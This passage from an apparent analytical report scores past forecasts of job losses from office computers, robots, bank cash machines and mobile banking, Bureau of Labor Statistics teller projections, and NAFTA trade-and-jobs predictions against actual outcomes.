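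The results for individual occupations suggest that the error came from the model instead. Leontief and Duchin expected the number of secretaries and typists to fall by 7% by 1995. It fell by more than that, and by 2000 it was down by about a third, from 4.9 million in 1983 to 3.3 million. One reason may be that managers began to type for themselves, as the Office of Technology Assessment had noticed in 1985. The forecast that the number of cashiers would rise by 39% was close. Nearly all of the error was in the remaining clerical jobs, such as receptionists, insurance adjusters and teachers' aides. Leontief and Duchin expected about 11 million of these in 1995, but there were about 14 million.

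The model also missed new occupations, because its table was built on existing jobs. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) reports that about 70% of the million American software developers in 2000 had new job titles. Because the model assumed no technical progress except in computers, it projected that feeding a growing population would require 46% more farm workers by 1995, but farm employment barely changed.

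For robots, by contrast, forecasters got the adoption rate wrong. The National Academies describe a 1985 input-output study by David Howell, who assumed that American industry would have between 72,000 and 285,000 robots in 1990 and calculated a net loss of 168,000 to 718,000 jobs. The actual number of robots was about 40,000. At Howell's rate of roughly 2.4 jobs per robot, they would have displaced about 95,000 workers. In a 1983 study, the Hunts had forecast a loss of 68,000 to 134,000 jobs.

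### The sceptics

Levitan and Johnson, in *The future of work* (1982), expected "evolutionary rather than revolutionary change" because factories would not scrap working machines and robots were expensive. The head of the largest American robot maker had calculated that replacing 5% of blue-collar workers in the Western industrial countries would cost $3 billion a year for forty years. Levitan and Johnson also noted that fewer than 10,000 robots were sold a year, while the labor force exceeded 100 million. They were right about robots and total employment.

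Their forecasts about offices and about who would gain from automation were less accurate. They thought most executives would refuse to give up their personal secretaries. They also expected workers to keep receiving benefits from automation, such as shorter workweeks and earlier retirement, but over the next two decades the workweek hardly changed and the long fall in the retirement age ended.

Levitan and Johnson noticed that many alarming figures counted jobs "affected" by automation rather than jobs lost. They cite a Carnegie-Mellon estimate that automation would eventually affect 38 million of 50 million white-collar jobs. *Unionized or Computerized*, an article in the radical science magazine *Science for the People*, took the same numbers from *Business Week* and reported that the 38 million jobs would be "automated". Scoring that version could mean scoring a forecast the Carnegie-Mellon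 researchers never made.

The Hunts were optimistic because the economy had added 4.1 million clerical jobs between 1972 and 1982. They attributed 3.0 million of these to general growth, 0.6 million to the expansion of industries that employ many clerks, and about 0.5 million to a rise in the share of clerks within industries. But that share had already begun to fall in finance, the heaviest user of office computers. The Hunts saw this as a sign of automation but expected growth to outweigh it. They forecast that clerical employment would grow as fast as total employment or slightly slower, and that the number of secretaries would "definitely increase".

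They were right that clerical work would not shrink in the following decade, but it grew less than half as fast as total employment, and the number of secretaries fell. Their warning against overestimating the technology held up better. They criticized a 1984 study by David Roessner of Georgia Tech, who forecast that banks would employ 25% fewer clerical workers in 2000 than in 1980, and insurers 39% fewer. His forecast assumed widespread voice recognition by 1992 and software that could write itself by 1998, but software that writes software came into wide use only in the 2020s.

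Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, tried to explain why experts disagreed so much about automation's effect on unemployment. *Advances In Automation Prompt Concern Over Increased U.S. Unemployment* (1982), which drew on interviews and more than 100 publications, gave three reasons: experts disagreed about how fast employers would adopt the technology, many other things also affected unemployment, and nobody had measured the net effect of earlier automation. The report can't be scored because it made no forecast of its own about long-run unemployment.

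The agency also found hardly any evidence on what happened to displaced workers. The one recent study it described followed 44 of more than 1,000 typesetters who had lost their jobs to automation in New York. Many had trouble finding work that used their skills or matched their old pay. Evidence on employers was slightly better. The National Academies cite Paul Osterman, who found that industries adopting computers in the 1970s first cut clerical and managerial jobs and then, within a few years, restored some but not all of them. The National Academies point out that the people hired later may not have been those who had lost their jobs.

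### Clerical work in 1990, 2000 and now

A forecast decline can happen later than predicted. The table uses the government's household survey and counts cashiers as clerical workers throughout, as statisticians did in 1982. Leontief and Duchin started from a different estimate of the clerical share, so the last two columns compare percentage declines. Their figures for 1990 and 2000 assume a steady pace.

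| Year | Clerical workers | Share of employment | Fall in share since 1982 | Fall implied by Leontief and Duchin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 18.4 million | 18.5% | | |
| 1990 | About 21 million | 18% | 3% | 17% |
| 1995 | About 21 million | 17% | 9% | 26% |
| 2000 | About 22 million | 16% | 14% | 35% |
| 2024 | About 20 million | 12% to 13% | About 32% | No forecast |

Leontief and Duchin's forecast was wrong for both 1990 and 2000. The fall they expected by 1995 in clerical workers' share of employment did not happen until the second half of the 2010s, more than 20 years late. The number of clerical workers has dropped since 2000 but is still higher than in 1982. Changes in job classifications make the 2024 figures approximate.

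How much credit the forecast deserves depends on the naive forecast it is compared with. It did worse than a forecast of no change in the clerical share, with a skill score of about −0.6 for 2000. But the share had risen from 12% in 1950 to nearly 20% in 1980, and extending that trend would have given 23% in 2000. Leontief and Duchin did better than that forecast, with a score of about 0.45. They foresaw the end of the long rise but predicted a much faster decline than occurred. The error mattered a great deal for a clerk who was 45 in 1982, because most of the decline came after she had retired.

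Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer on technology and the economy, repeated the alarm in 1995. According to a quotation in Elon University's database of predictions, he wrote that as many as 90 million of 124 million American jobs were "potentially vulnerable" to automation. Employment had grown to about 135 million by 2000 and 161 million by 2024, but the claim can't be scored because Rifkin gave no date and didn't say that any of the jobs would disappear. He also named occupations "destined for virtual extinction", again without a date. Of these, telephone operators have almost disappeared and there are far fewer secretaries, but about a million receptionists remain and the number of managers has grown.

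### Who foresaw the shrinking middle?

Between 1983 and 2000, managers and professionals grew from 23% to 30% of American workers. Clerical, craft and factory workers, most of whom earned mid-level wages, fell from about 44% to 38%. Low-paid service workers, such as cleaners and kitchen staff, stayed at around 14%. Economists use the term "job polarization" for the growth of high- and low-paid work at the expense of mid-paid work. Maarten Goos and Alan Manning, who popularized the term, found the pattern in Britain over a similar period. In the United States, low-paid work grew mainly after 2000.

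David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed the usual explanation in 2003. Computers follow explicit rules, so they replace people in routine tasks such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly. Managers and engineers become more productive with a computer, while cleaning a room or caring for a patient is hard to reduce to rules.

Neither camp predicted the whole pattern. Leontief and Duchin foresaw the decline of clerical work and strong growth in the professions. But they also expected 34% more factory operatives by 1995 and only 11% more managers, and both forecasts were badly wrong. Official projections did better on operatives. The economists Barry Bluestone and Bennett Harrison argued from 1982 that low-wage service jobs were replacing middle-wage factory jobs. They blamed plant closures, trade and weaker unions more than computers, and they paid less attention to growth at the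 top. *The Deskilling vs Upskilling Debate*, a Cornell paper from about 1990, focused on the top instead, predicting a shortage of college graduates by 2000 and a growing pay advantage for skilled workers. That advantage grew, though more slowly in the 1990s than in the 1980s.

The pessimists did better on inequality. Leontief warned in 1983 that the benefits of the new machines would not reach everyone equally. In 2016, Conversable Economist judged that he had been wrong about unemployment but right about rising inequality and shrinking opportunities for low-skilled workers. The National Academies panel, which was right about total employment, saw little evidence in 1987 that technology was making incomes less equal. It also expected no substantial change in the skills people would need to get or keep a job.

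Economists still disagree about how much of the rise in wage inequality computers explain. Alan Krueger estimated in 1993 that people who used a computer at work earned 10% to 15% more than similar people who did not. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied in 1997 that German workers who used pencils earned a similar premium. Since pencils had not raised productivity in the 1980s, the computer premium may have arisen only because better-paid people were given computers first.

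Another objection is that automation also advanced quickly between the late 1940s and the mid-1970s, when wages rose at about the same pace for everyone. Most inequality is between people in the same occupation, so a shift from clerks to managers and cleaners can't explain it. The gap between middle and top earners also kept widening after 2000, when most job growth was in the lowest-paid occupations. A falling minimum wage (after inflation) and weaker unions are rival explanations, especially for the 1980s.

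The case that automation changed the wage structure has since become stronger. In 2022 Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50% to 70% of the change in the American wage structure since 1980 to the falling relative wages of groups who had done routine work in industries that automated quickly. Their estimate covers industrial machinery as well as office computers. It supports Leontief's worry about who would benefit, but he gave no figure for how unequal wages would become, so his forecast can be judged only on its direction.

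### Scorecard

| Claim | Author, year | Claim type | Direction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rises from cycle to cycle | Leontief, 1982 | Total employment | Alarming | Above 10% in 1982, 4.0% in 2000 | Wrong |
| Technology will not benefit everyone equally | Leontief, 1983 | Distribution | Alarming | Wage inequality rose | Right on direction |
| Computers cut the labor needed in 2000 by 8% to 12% | Leontief and Duchin, 1986 | Technology | Alarming | No separate measure of computers' effect | Cannot be scored |
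| No dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy adjusts | Leontief and Duchin, 1986 | Total employment | Reassuring | 4.0% in 2000 | Right |
| Clerical share of jobs falls by 26% by 1995 | Leontief and Duchin, 1986 | Speed | Alarming | Down 9% by 1995 and 14% by 2000 | Wrong, more than 20 years too early |
| Clerical jobs grow at or slightly below the average rate | Hunt and Hunt, 1986 | Total employment | Reassuring | Grew less than half as fast as all jobs | Partly right |
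| The number of secretaries will increase | Hunt and Hunt, 1986 | Total employment | Reassuring | Down by about a third by 2000 | Wrong |
| Robots displace 68,000 to 134,000 workers by 1990 | Hunt and Hunt, 1983 | Technology | Reassuring | Roughly 95,000, estimated from the number of robots | Right |
| Robots displace at least 168,000 workers by 1990 | Howell, 1985 | Technology | Alarming | Roughly 95,000, on the same estimate | Wrong |
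| Software writes itself by 1998 | Roessner, 1984 | Technology | Alarming | Wide use only in the 2020s | Wrong |
| Automation brings gradual change, not mass job loss | Levitan and Johnson, 1982 | Speed | Reassuring | About 35 million more jobs by 2000 | Right |
| Workers gain through shorter weeks and earlier retirement | Levitan and Johnson, 1982 | Distribution | Reassuring | Little change in either by 2000 | Wrong |
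| Skills needed for work will not change substantially | National Academies, 1987 | Distribution | Reassuring | Pay advantage of graduates rose | Wrong, if pay reflects skills |
| Low-wage services replace middle-wage factory jobs | Bluestone and Harrison, 1982 | Distribution | Alarming | The middle shrank, but high-paid work grew most before 2000 | Partly right |
| Up to 90 million US jobs are vulnerable | Rifkin, 1995 | Total employment | Alarming | No date or stated loss | Cannot be scored |

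## Scoring the forecasts for bank tellers and other occupations

Clerical work shrank about twenty years later than Leontief and Duchin expected. The delay was longer for bank tellers. In the early 1970s forecasters said that the cash machine would take over most of the job, but teller numbers held up for more than thirty years. By then economists were using tellers as the standard example of a false alarm about automation, but the number of tellers then fell by more than a third. How accurate the original forecast appears therefore depends largely on the year in which it is scored.

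### The alarm, 1973 to 1997

American banks installed their first cash machine in 1969. Four years later, *The New York Times* reported that machines would replace "up to 75 percent" of tellers, according to a quotation on the blog of MX, a banking software company. Equipment makers and the popular press also expected cash and checks to disappear soon. Berger and Humphrey's *The Role of Interstate Banking in the Diffusion of Electronic Payments Technology* found that electronic payments still made up less than 0.5% of all payments in 1983.

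Banks had good reason to buy ATMs. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, puts the cost of a transaction at 27 cents with an ATM and $1.07 with a teller. Even so, adoption took decades. The Federal Reserve's *Households' Access to and Use of Electronic Banking, 1989-2007* reports 19,000 ATMs in 1980, 80,000 in 1990 and 273,000 in 2000.

Alarm about bank jobs looked most plausible in the mid-1990s. Bank employment had peaked at about 1.5 million in 1989 and was more than 6% lower by 1996. In *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, Morisi (1996) blamed bank failures and mergers, and thought cash machines may have contributed. In *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?*, Craig (1997), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, blamed machines and software for nearly all of the decline, because mergers seemed to cut staff by only 1%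 or 2%. Craig reported that some analysts expected banks to lose as many as 400,000 jobs over the next decade, more than a quarter of all bank jobs.

Others expected branches to shrink or close. Radecki (1997), at the New York Fed, calculated that branch employment could fall by half if banks reorganized as Wells Fargo planned to do in California. The bank wanted to replace about 1,000 traditional branches with 250 traditional ones and 250 small ones in supermarkets. Spiegel, Gart and Gart predicted in 1996 that banks generally would close many branches.

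Instead, the number of branches rose from 58,000 in 1996 to 79,000 in 2007, and bank employment began to grow again.

Craig also looked at where people went when they left banking. Between 1988 and 1996, about 78% of those who had worked mainly in banking in a given year were still there the following March. Another 13.5% had jobs in other industries, 6% were outside the labor force and about 2% were unemployed. More than half of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 26 weeks. The figures include people who left by choice, and Craig had no information on what those who left earned afterwards. Still, the figures suggest that a small group suffered much of the hardship.

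### Bessen's explanation

James Bessen of Boston University gave a reassuring account of bank tellers in *Toil and Technology* (2015), responding to recent warnings about computers, including Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk. He reported that cash machines had cut the number of tellers in the average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Because branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more, increasing the number of urban branches by 43%. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

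If $B$ is the number of branches and $s$ the staff in each, total staff are

$$N = B \times s$$

By Bessen's figures, the number of tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of branches rose by 43%. Keeping the total number of tellers constant would have required a 54% rise. For every 1,000 tellers employed in 1988, the original branches would have needed only 650 in 2004, and the new branches would have brought the total back to 930. Branch growth therefore offset 80% of the loss.

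The figures he took for tellers per branch, 20 and 13, count all the employees of a commercial bank branch, including managers and loan officers. *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008) reports the same numbers with that definition. The national total supports this reading. The United States had 47,000 branches in 1988, and 20 tellers in each would make 940,000, nearly twice as many as there were.

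The 43% rise in urban branches also needs correcting. It runs to 2006, two years beyond the staffing figures, and covers only commercial banks. Many of their new branches replaced those of savings associations, a separate type of lender that was in steep decline. Across both types of lender, the number of urban branches rose by only 13%.

| Per 1,000 branch staff in 1988 | Commercial banks only | Banks and savings associations |
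|---|---|---|
| Staff needed in 2004 without new branches | 650 | About 710 |
| Staff needed with the actual growth in branches | 930 | About 800 |
| Share of the loss that new branches made up | 80% | About a third |

The second column assumes that savings associations ran a quarter of all branches in 1988. Their branches were smaller, with about 13 staff in 1988 and 12 in 2004.

Teller employment held up better than either column implies, rising from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002 (econlife, 2015). Either banks cut other branch staff faster than tellers, or the staffing figures, which Hannan and Hanweck call rough, are quite inaccurate.

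### What deregulation contributed

Many states used to limit how many branches a bank could open, and most lifted these limits in the 1980s and 1990s. Hannan and Hanweck compared more than 2,000 local markets and found that cities in states that allowed free branching statewide had about 10% more branches. If every city had gained free branching after 1988, deregulation would account for about a quarter of the growth in commercial bank branches, or most of the growth in all branches. The true share is smaller, because many states had changed their laws before 1988. In Illinois, which had been unusually strict, the number of banking offices rose by 66% between 1994 and 2006, compared with 27% for commercial banks nationally.

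The population also grew by 21% between 1988 and 2005, and total real disposable income grew by nearly 66%. Hannan and Hanweck estimate that this growth alone would have raised the number of urban branches by about 38%, although falling interest rates had the opposite effect. They had no way to measure how many branches banks opened as a result of cash machines making branches cheaper. Bessen's account of the branch boom is therefore plausible but unproven. Conversable Economist mentioned the looser branching laws when it retold the story, but most later versions leave them out.

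### Why the counts of tellers disagree

The decline after 2010 appears in every recent series, but its size depends on who is counted. Oks counts full-time tellers, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections cover all teller jobs, including part-time ones.

| Year | All teller jobs | Full-time tellers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | About 500,000 | | |
| 2006 | About 608,000 | | |
| 2010 | About 560,000 | 332,000 | 1.7 |
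| 2016 | About 503,000 | 235,000 | 2.1 |
| 2022 | About 360,000 | 164,000 | 2.2 |

Part-time work explains some of the gap but probably not all of it, because that would require more than half of tellers to have been part-time by 2022. Job titles are the other likely reason. Employers supply most of the data on all jobs, whereas full-time counts of this kind normally come from household surveys, in which people describe their own work. Banks have been renaming tellers "universal bankers" or "relationship bankers", and people with those titles may not call themselves tellers.

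Kiernan's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that more than 340,000 teller jobs remain, nearly 30% fewer than in 2010. The decline is nearly 40% if measured from the Bureau's figure of 560,000. The number of full-time tellers fell by half in twelve years.

Whether a claim is right can even depend on the choice of data series. Vice President J. D. Vance told *The New York Times* that the country has more tellers today than when the cash machine was created. Oks replies that it has "far fewer". But the University of Michigan's Ford School puts the number of teller jobs in 1970 at just under 300,000. If that figure is comparable with today's count of all teller jobs, Vance is narrowly right, though total employment has roughly doubled since then.

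Older claims have the same problem. According to the book *Moths to the Flame*, American banks shed almost 180,000 tellers, over a third of the total, between 1983 and 1993. But the Bureau counted 559,000 tellers in 1994, more than in 1985.

### The fall after 2010

*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, November 2015) reported that the number of full-time-equivalent bank tellers had grown by 2.0% a year since 2000. Its data ended in 2013, and averaging over the whole period hid the shift from growth to decline. The Bureau's count of teller jobs had already been falling for several years.

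Oks attributes the fall to mobile banking. Cash machines had stopped spreading long before, but smartphones let customers pay bills and deposit checks without visiting a branch. Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, reports that branches were the main way of banking for 36% of customers in 2007 and 9% in 2025.

Branch closures explain about half of the decline in teller jobs. According to the Richmond Fed, the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, or 22%. Teller jobs fell by nearly 40%, so the number of tellers per branch must also have dropped by about 22%. Oks's argument that the teller disappeared with the branch doesn't account for the drop in tellers per branch, although phones probably reduced the work in the surviving branches too.

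Mobile banking was one of several changes. One of Oks's readers pointed out that 44% of Americans already banked online by computer in 2005, when teller jobs were still increasing. The financial crisis then pushed interest rates close to zero, which made deposits less valuable to banks. Hannan and Hanweck had found that a 10% lower return on a bank's assets was associated with about 3% fewer urban branches. Mobile banking is still the best single explanation, because closures continued after interest rates rose in 2022, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other changes.

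### The verdict at three dates

People have drawn two lessons from Bessen's example. The narrow one is that cash machines did not reduce the number of tellers, and the later decline doesn't refute it. The broad one is that an occupation survives when machines take over its main tasks. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) suggested the broad lesson nine years into the decline, and the technology trade group CCIA suggested it again in *What Bank Tellers and Radiologists Can Tell Us about Our Job Security* (2026).

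| Stopping date | Teller jobs | Alarm: machines replace up to 75% of tellers | Broad lesson: automated occupations keep their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | About 500,000 | Wrong | Right |
| 2010 | About 560,000 | Wrong | Right |
| 2025 | About 340,000 | Partly right | Wrong |

The alarm about teller jobs scores "partly right" for 2025 because there are about 44% fewer of these jobs than in 2006. But it was wrong about which machine would cause the losses, it included no date, and its "up to" wording would fit almost any loss.

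A teller who was 45 in 1980 could retire before the decline, as could office clerks of the same generation. Schickling makes this point about mid-career tellers of the 1980s. By age 45, a teller who started at 25 in 2006 had seen more than 40% of teller jobs disappear. Kiernan finds that only 4% of tellers move into higher-paying roles such as loan officer, and that 83% lack the bachelor's degree most of those roles require. Typical pay in the newer "universal banker" jobs has fallen from nearly $70,000 in the early 2010s to about $52,000, although Bessen had expected tellers' remaining skills to become more valuable.

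Bessen thought the teller might be typical of automated occupations, but his other examples have had mixed results. Barcode scanners cut checkout times by 18% to 19%, yet cashier jobs, measured in full-time equivalents, grew by 2.1% a year from 1980 to 2013, though they have stopped growing since. The number of paralegals has continued to increase, even though software had taken over their document searches. Across all occupations, Bessen found that those that used computers more grew faster, but largely at the expense of other occupations in the same industry, and the net effect on total employment was close to zero.

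### The Bureau's projections for tellers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in hundreds of occupations about ten years ahead, originally every two years and more recently every year. Students and career advisers rely on these projections. The table shows two early rounds for tellers and the five consecutive rounds from 2006 to 2014. Outcomes are approximate because the Bureau has changed its job classifications.

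| Period | Jobs at the start | Projected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2005 | 559,000 | −27% | About +4% |
| 2000–2010 | 499,000 | −12% | +12% |
| 2006–2016 | 608,000 | +13% | −17% |
| 2008–2018 | 600,000 | +6% | About −21% |
| 2010–2020 | 560,000 | +1% | About −23% |
| 2012–2022 | 545,000 | +1% | About −34% |
| 2014–2024 | 520,000 | −8% | About −34% |

The Bureau projected a decline in teller jobs during years when they were growing, and later projected growth after they had begun to fall. Of these seven projections, only the last got the direction right, and the loss it projected was far too small. (The 2002 round, which projected modest growth, also got the direction right.) As late as 2012, the Bureau expected a slight increase. PaymentsJournal wrote that teller jobs would decline "but not drastically" under the Bureau's projection of an 8% loss from 2014 to 2024.

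The Bureau's forecasts missed by an average of 28 percentage points. A forecast of no change would have missed by about 21 points, which gives the Bureau a skill score of −0.36. The Bureau did better against a naive trend that repeats the growth of the previous ten years. For the rounds starting in 2010, 2012 and 2014, that trend gives changes of +12%, +3% and −7%, with an average error of 33 points against the Bureau's 28, for a skill score of 0.14. But the forecast periods overlap heavily, so the seven misses in the table are closer to two independent ones.

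News reports can also misstate projections. Bankrate reported that teller jobs fell by "a little more than 8 percent" within a year of a later forecast, from 502,700 to 481,490. The drop between those two figures is 4.2%, and the 8% was probably the projected loss for the whole decade.

### The Bureau's wider record

The forecasts for tellers were unusually poor. In its own evaluation, the Bureau found that its 1996–2006 projections beat naive models, although they missed the housing boom and the rise in oil prices. Two later projections of total employment also beat a simple forecast that repeats the previous decade's growth. In the Monthly Labor Review's *Employment by occupation* (2007), the Bureau projected growth of 10.4% from 2006 to 2016, but growth was only about 4% because of the Great Recession. For 2014 to 2024, it projected 6.5%, and the outcome was 13.0%. The simple forecast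 would have given about 14% for the first period and 3% for the second, so the Bureau's errors were about a third smaller in both.

For individual occupations, *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2024) finds that the Bureau often gets the direction right but understates how much the mix of jobs changes by a factor of two to three. The Bureau's projections did well on health care and worst where technology was changing quickly. It projected 23% growth in the number of data scientists, but the number grew by 553%, though some of that growth may be people whose job title changed while their work stayed the same. It expected retail sales jobs to hold steady, but they declined after 2014. In 2010 it projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7% over the next decade, but it fell by almost half.

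The Bureau of Labor Statistics is deliberately cautious. It assumes that technology will keep changing work at about its past pace, arguing that employers and workers need time to fit new tools into their business. It adjusts for a new technology only "conservatively, where there is convincing evidence for a change". Its analysts compare research on a technology with employment trends and ask whether the effect will continue or fade. When a technology is too new to appear in the data, they need enough evidence to judge both the direction and the size of its effect. Analysts using this method will usually recognize a turning point only after it has passed. In 2008, when the first banking apps appeared, there was no evidence from which to judge the direction and size of their effect on tellers.

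Small projected changes are not always a mistake, however. Suppose an occupation is equally likely to grow by 30% or shrink by 30%. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is no change, even though the number of jobs is certain to move by 30%. Good forecasts should therefore vary less than outcomes do. If $\sigma_a$ is the spread of actual changes across occupations, $\sigma_p$ the spread of projected changes and $\rho$ the correlation between them, the best multiplier for the projections, measured from their average, is

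$$k = \rho \, \frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_p}$$

If Heppner's factor is read as a ratio of spreads of about 2.5, larger projections would have been more accurate only if the correlation was above 0.4. Below that, the Bureau was right to project small changes, and even smaller ones might have been more accurate. For tellers, the correlation across the seven rounds was negative, so larger projections would have increased the errors. Heppner's recommendation that the Bureau publish ranges makes more sense than scaling up its numbers, since readers could see from a range how uncertain a projection of "+1%" is.

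In its latest projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) expects total employment to grow 3.1% from 2024 to 2034. It acknowledges that AI could speed up technological change, but its method gives little weight to changes that have not yet reached the employment data. This matters for anyone who uses the projections as reassurance or as a warning.

### Scorecard

| Claim | Author, year | Claim type | Direction | Outcome | Verdict |
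|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace up to 75% of tellers | New York Times report, 1973 | Total employment | Alarming | About 500,000 tellers in 2000, 560,000 in 2010, 340,000 by 2025 | Wrong at 2000 and 2010, partly right at 2025 |
| Banks will close many branches | Spiegel, Gart and Gart, 1996 | Technology | Alarming | 21,000 more branches by 2007, then roughly 20,000 fewer after 2010 | Wrong at 10 years, right after 2010 |
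| Up to 400,000 banking jobs lost in a decade | Analysts cited by Craig, 1997 | Total employment | Alarming | Bank employment began to grow again | Wrong |
| Cash machines do not reduce the number of tellers | Bessen, 2015 | Total employment | Reassuring | No lasting fall while the machines spread | Right, though the reason is uncertain |
| Automated occupations keep their jobs, as tellers did | Later users of Bessen's example | Total employment | Reassuring | Teller jobs down nearly 40% since 2010 | Right at 2000 and 2010, wrong at 2025 |
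| 27% fewer tellers by 2005 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1995 | Total employment | Alarming | About 4% more | Wrong |
| 12% fewer tellers by 2010 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2001 | Total employment | Alarming | 12% more | Wrong |
| 13% more tellers by 2016 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2007 | Total employment | Reassuring | 17% fewer | Wrong |
| 8% fewer tellers by 2024 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2015 | Total employment | Alarming | About 34% fewer | Partly right |
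| 10.4% more jobs in total by 2016 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2007 | Total employment | Reassuring | About 4% more | Partly right |
| 6.5% more jobs in total by 2024 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2015 | Total employment | Reassuring | 13.0% more | Partly right |

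## Scoring the forecasts about trade with Mexico and China

American bank tellers worked alongside cash machines for more than thirty years before their numbers fell, but foreign competition can close a town's main employer within a few years. Trade is therefore a more direct test of how fast places and workers recover. Trade agreements also have known starting dates. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which added Mexico to an existing agreement between the United States and Canada, took effect in January 1994, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Before both events, economists and politicians forecast what would happen to American jobs, often with a number and a date.

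A firm that automates usually keeps producing in the same country with fewer workers, whereas imports can replace the whole factory and take business from its local suppliers. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2016), in *The China Shock*, found almost no correlation between an area's exposure to Chinese imports and its exposure to computers that take over routine work. Trade can also create jobs through exports, which have no close equivalent in automation. Forecasts about trade flows take the place here of the forecasts about technology in earlier cases, because trade flows determine how large a shock people have to absorb.

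### The NAFTA job numbers

The most cited forecast came from Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott of the Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank. In a 1993 passage reprinted in Citizens Trade Campaign's *Pro-Nafta Forecasts Have Failed Spectacularly* (2011), they predicted a U.S. trade surplus with Mexico of $7 billion to $9 billion a year by 1995. They converted the surplus into jobs with a simple multiplier. An earlier version of the calculation assumed 14,500 new jobs for every extra $1 billion of surplus, or about 130,000 for a $9 billion improvement. Hufbauer later raised the estimate in *North American Free Trade Agreement* to about 171,000 net new jobs by 1995, compared with 1990.

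The forecast of 170,000 jobs grew as politicians repeated it. According to *False Prophets* (1995), by Thea Lee of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that opposed the agreement, the US Trade Representative's office rounded the number up to 200,000. Lee writes that this figure then became the "consensus" of economists and eventually the minimum, although most other models predicted no change in employment. President Clinton promised 200,000 jobs in the first two years and a million in the first five, as quoted in Coalition for Prosperous America's *Why Economic Forecasts of the Effects of Trade Action Are Consistently Wrong*.

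The U.S. trade surplus with Mexico fell from $5.4 billion in 1992 to $1.3 billion in 1994, and became a deficit of $15.8 billion in 1995. The midpoint of Hufbauer and Schott's forecast range was off by $23.8 billion. A forecast of no change from 1992 would have been off by $21.2 billion, so their skill score is −0.12.

The forecasters' best excuse is the Mexican currency crisis. The peso lost almost half its value after December 1994, which made Mexican goods cheaper for Americans and American goods more expensive for Mexicans. But most of the US surplus had disappeared before the crisis, and the deficit kept growing after Mexico recovered, reaching $24.6 billion in 2000. Hufbauer gave up the job forecast within two years. Lee quotes him as putting the effect on jobs at "approximately zero" and resolving to "stay away from job forecasting".

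### The alarming forecasts

Clyde Prestowitz and three colleagues at the Economic Strategy Institute predicted that the U.S. trade deficit with Mexico would be $13.5 billion to $30 billion by 1999, depending on how fast Mexico's economy grew. In *Estimating the Effects of NAFTA*, Arnold (1993) reviewed their study and 18 others for the Congressional Budget Office. Arnold concluded that their prediction was out of line with the other studies and "most likely" wrong, and that a surplus was much more likely. The actual deficit in 1999 was $22.8 billion, near the middle of the predicted range.

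Prestowitz and colleagues then made the same mistake as Hufbauer and Schott, with a bigger multiplier. They assumed that each $1 billion of deficit eliminated 30,000 jobs, so they predicted a loss of 400,000 to 900,000. At that rate, the 1999 deficit should have eliminated about 680,000 jobs. But American employers added about 18 million jobs between 1993 and 1999, and unemployment fell from 6.9% to 4.2%. Arnold had explained that a multiplier would fail because, in the long run, wages adjust until employers want to hire about as many people as are looking for work. A trade deficit therefore changes which jobs exist more than how many. The United States had already had large trade deficits and full employment at the same time in the late 1980s.

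The most extreme figure came from Ross Perot, a businessman who had run for president in 1992, and his co-author Pat Choate. According to *Setting the Record Straight*, a rebuttal by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that supported NAFTA, they claimed the United States would lose up to 5.9 million jobs. That would have been about a third of all factory jobs, but factories employed slightly more people in 2000 than in 1993. Yu and Riley (2014), in *The Truth about NAFTA*, reply to Perot that the country had gained nearly 25 million jobs since the agreement, but this is weak evidence because the population was also growing.

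Lee's count of actual layoffs was much smaller than Perot's figure. By the middle of 1995, the Labor Department had certified almost 35,000 workers as having lost their jobs because of imports from Mexico or Canada or because their plant had moved there. The count leaves out workers who never applied and jobs at plants that companies built in Mexico instead of at home, but it would have to be far too low for Perot to be right.

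### What the models got right and left out

The 19 studies that Arnold reviewed mostly predicted very small effects on the United States. Mexico's economy was about 4% the size of the American one, US tariffs were already low, and the agreement removed them gradually. Models that allowed for extra investment in Mexico usually predicted a gain in American output of between 0 and 0.3%. Most estimated changes in real wages were below 1%.

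Burfisher, Robinson and Thierfelder (2001), in *The Impact of NAFTA on the United States*, concluded that the agreement had little effect on the American labor market and that economists' consensus had been right. In a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, they call the forecasts "basically correct" apart from the job multipliers. All three had helped to build one of the models that Arnold reviewed, so they were partly assessing their own work. Even so, their conclusion fits the evidence on total employment and average wages.

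Arnold's review doesn't show that the models could predict how workers would adjust. Most of them either assumed that total American employment would stay fixed or reported no change in it, so they could not have forecast a rise in joblessness. Arnold also left out studies of individual states and regions, and acknowledged that workers in shrinking industries would suffer "temporarily" without saying for how long.

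John McLaren and Shushanik Hakobyan later measured what happened to these workers, and Autor and colleagues summarize the results in their 2016 review. Between 1990 and 2000, the wages of high-school dropouts in the industries with the most tariff protection to lose grew 17 percentage points less than those of similar workers in unprotected industries. In the most vulnerable places, dropouts' wages grew 8 percentage points less than elsewhere, whatever industry they worked in. College graduates lost almost nothing. The national average wage could therefore change by a fraction of 1% even while a small group had large losses.

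Hufbauer and Schott defended NAFTA again years later, estimating that the gains from economic integration were at least ten times the costs. Even if they were right, a dropout in a textile town could still have ended up worse off, because the people who gained did not have to compensate those who lost.

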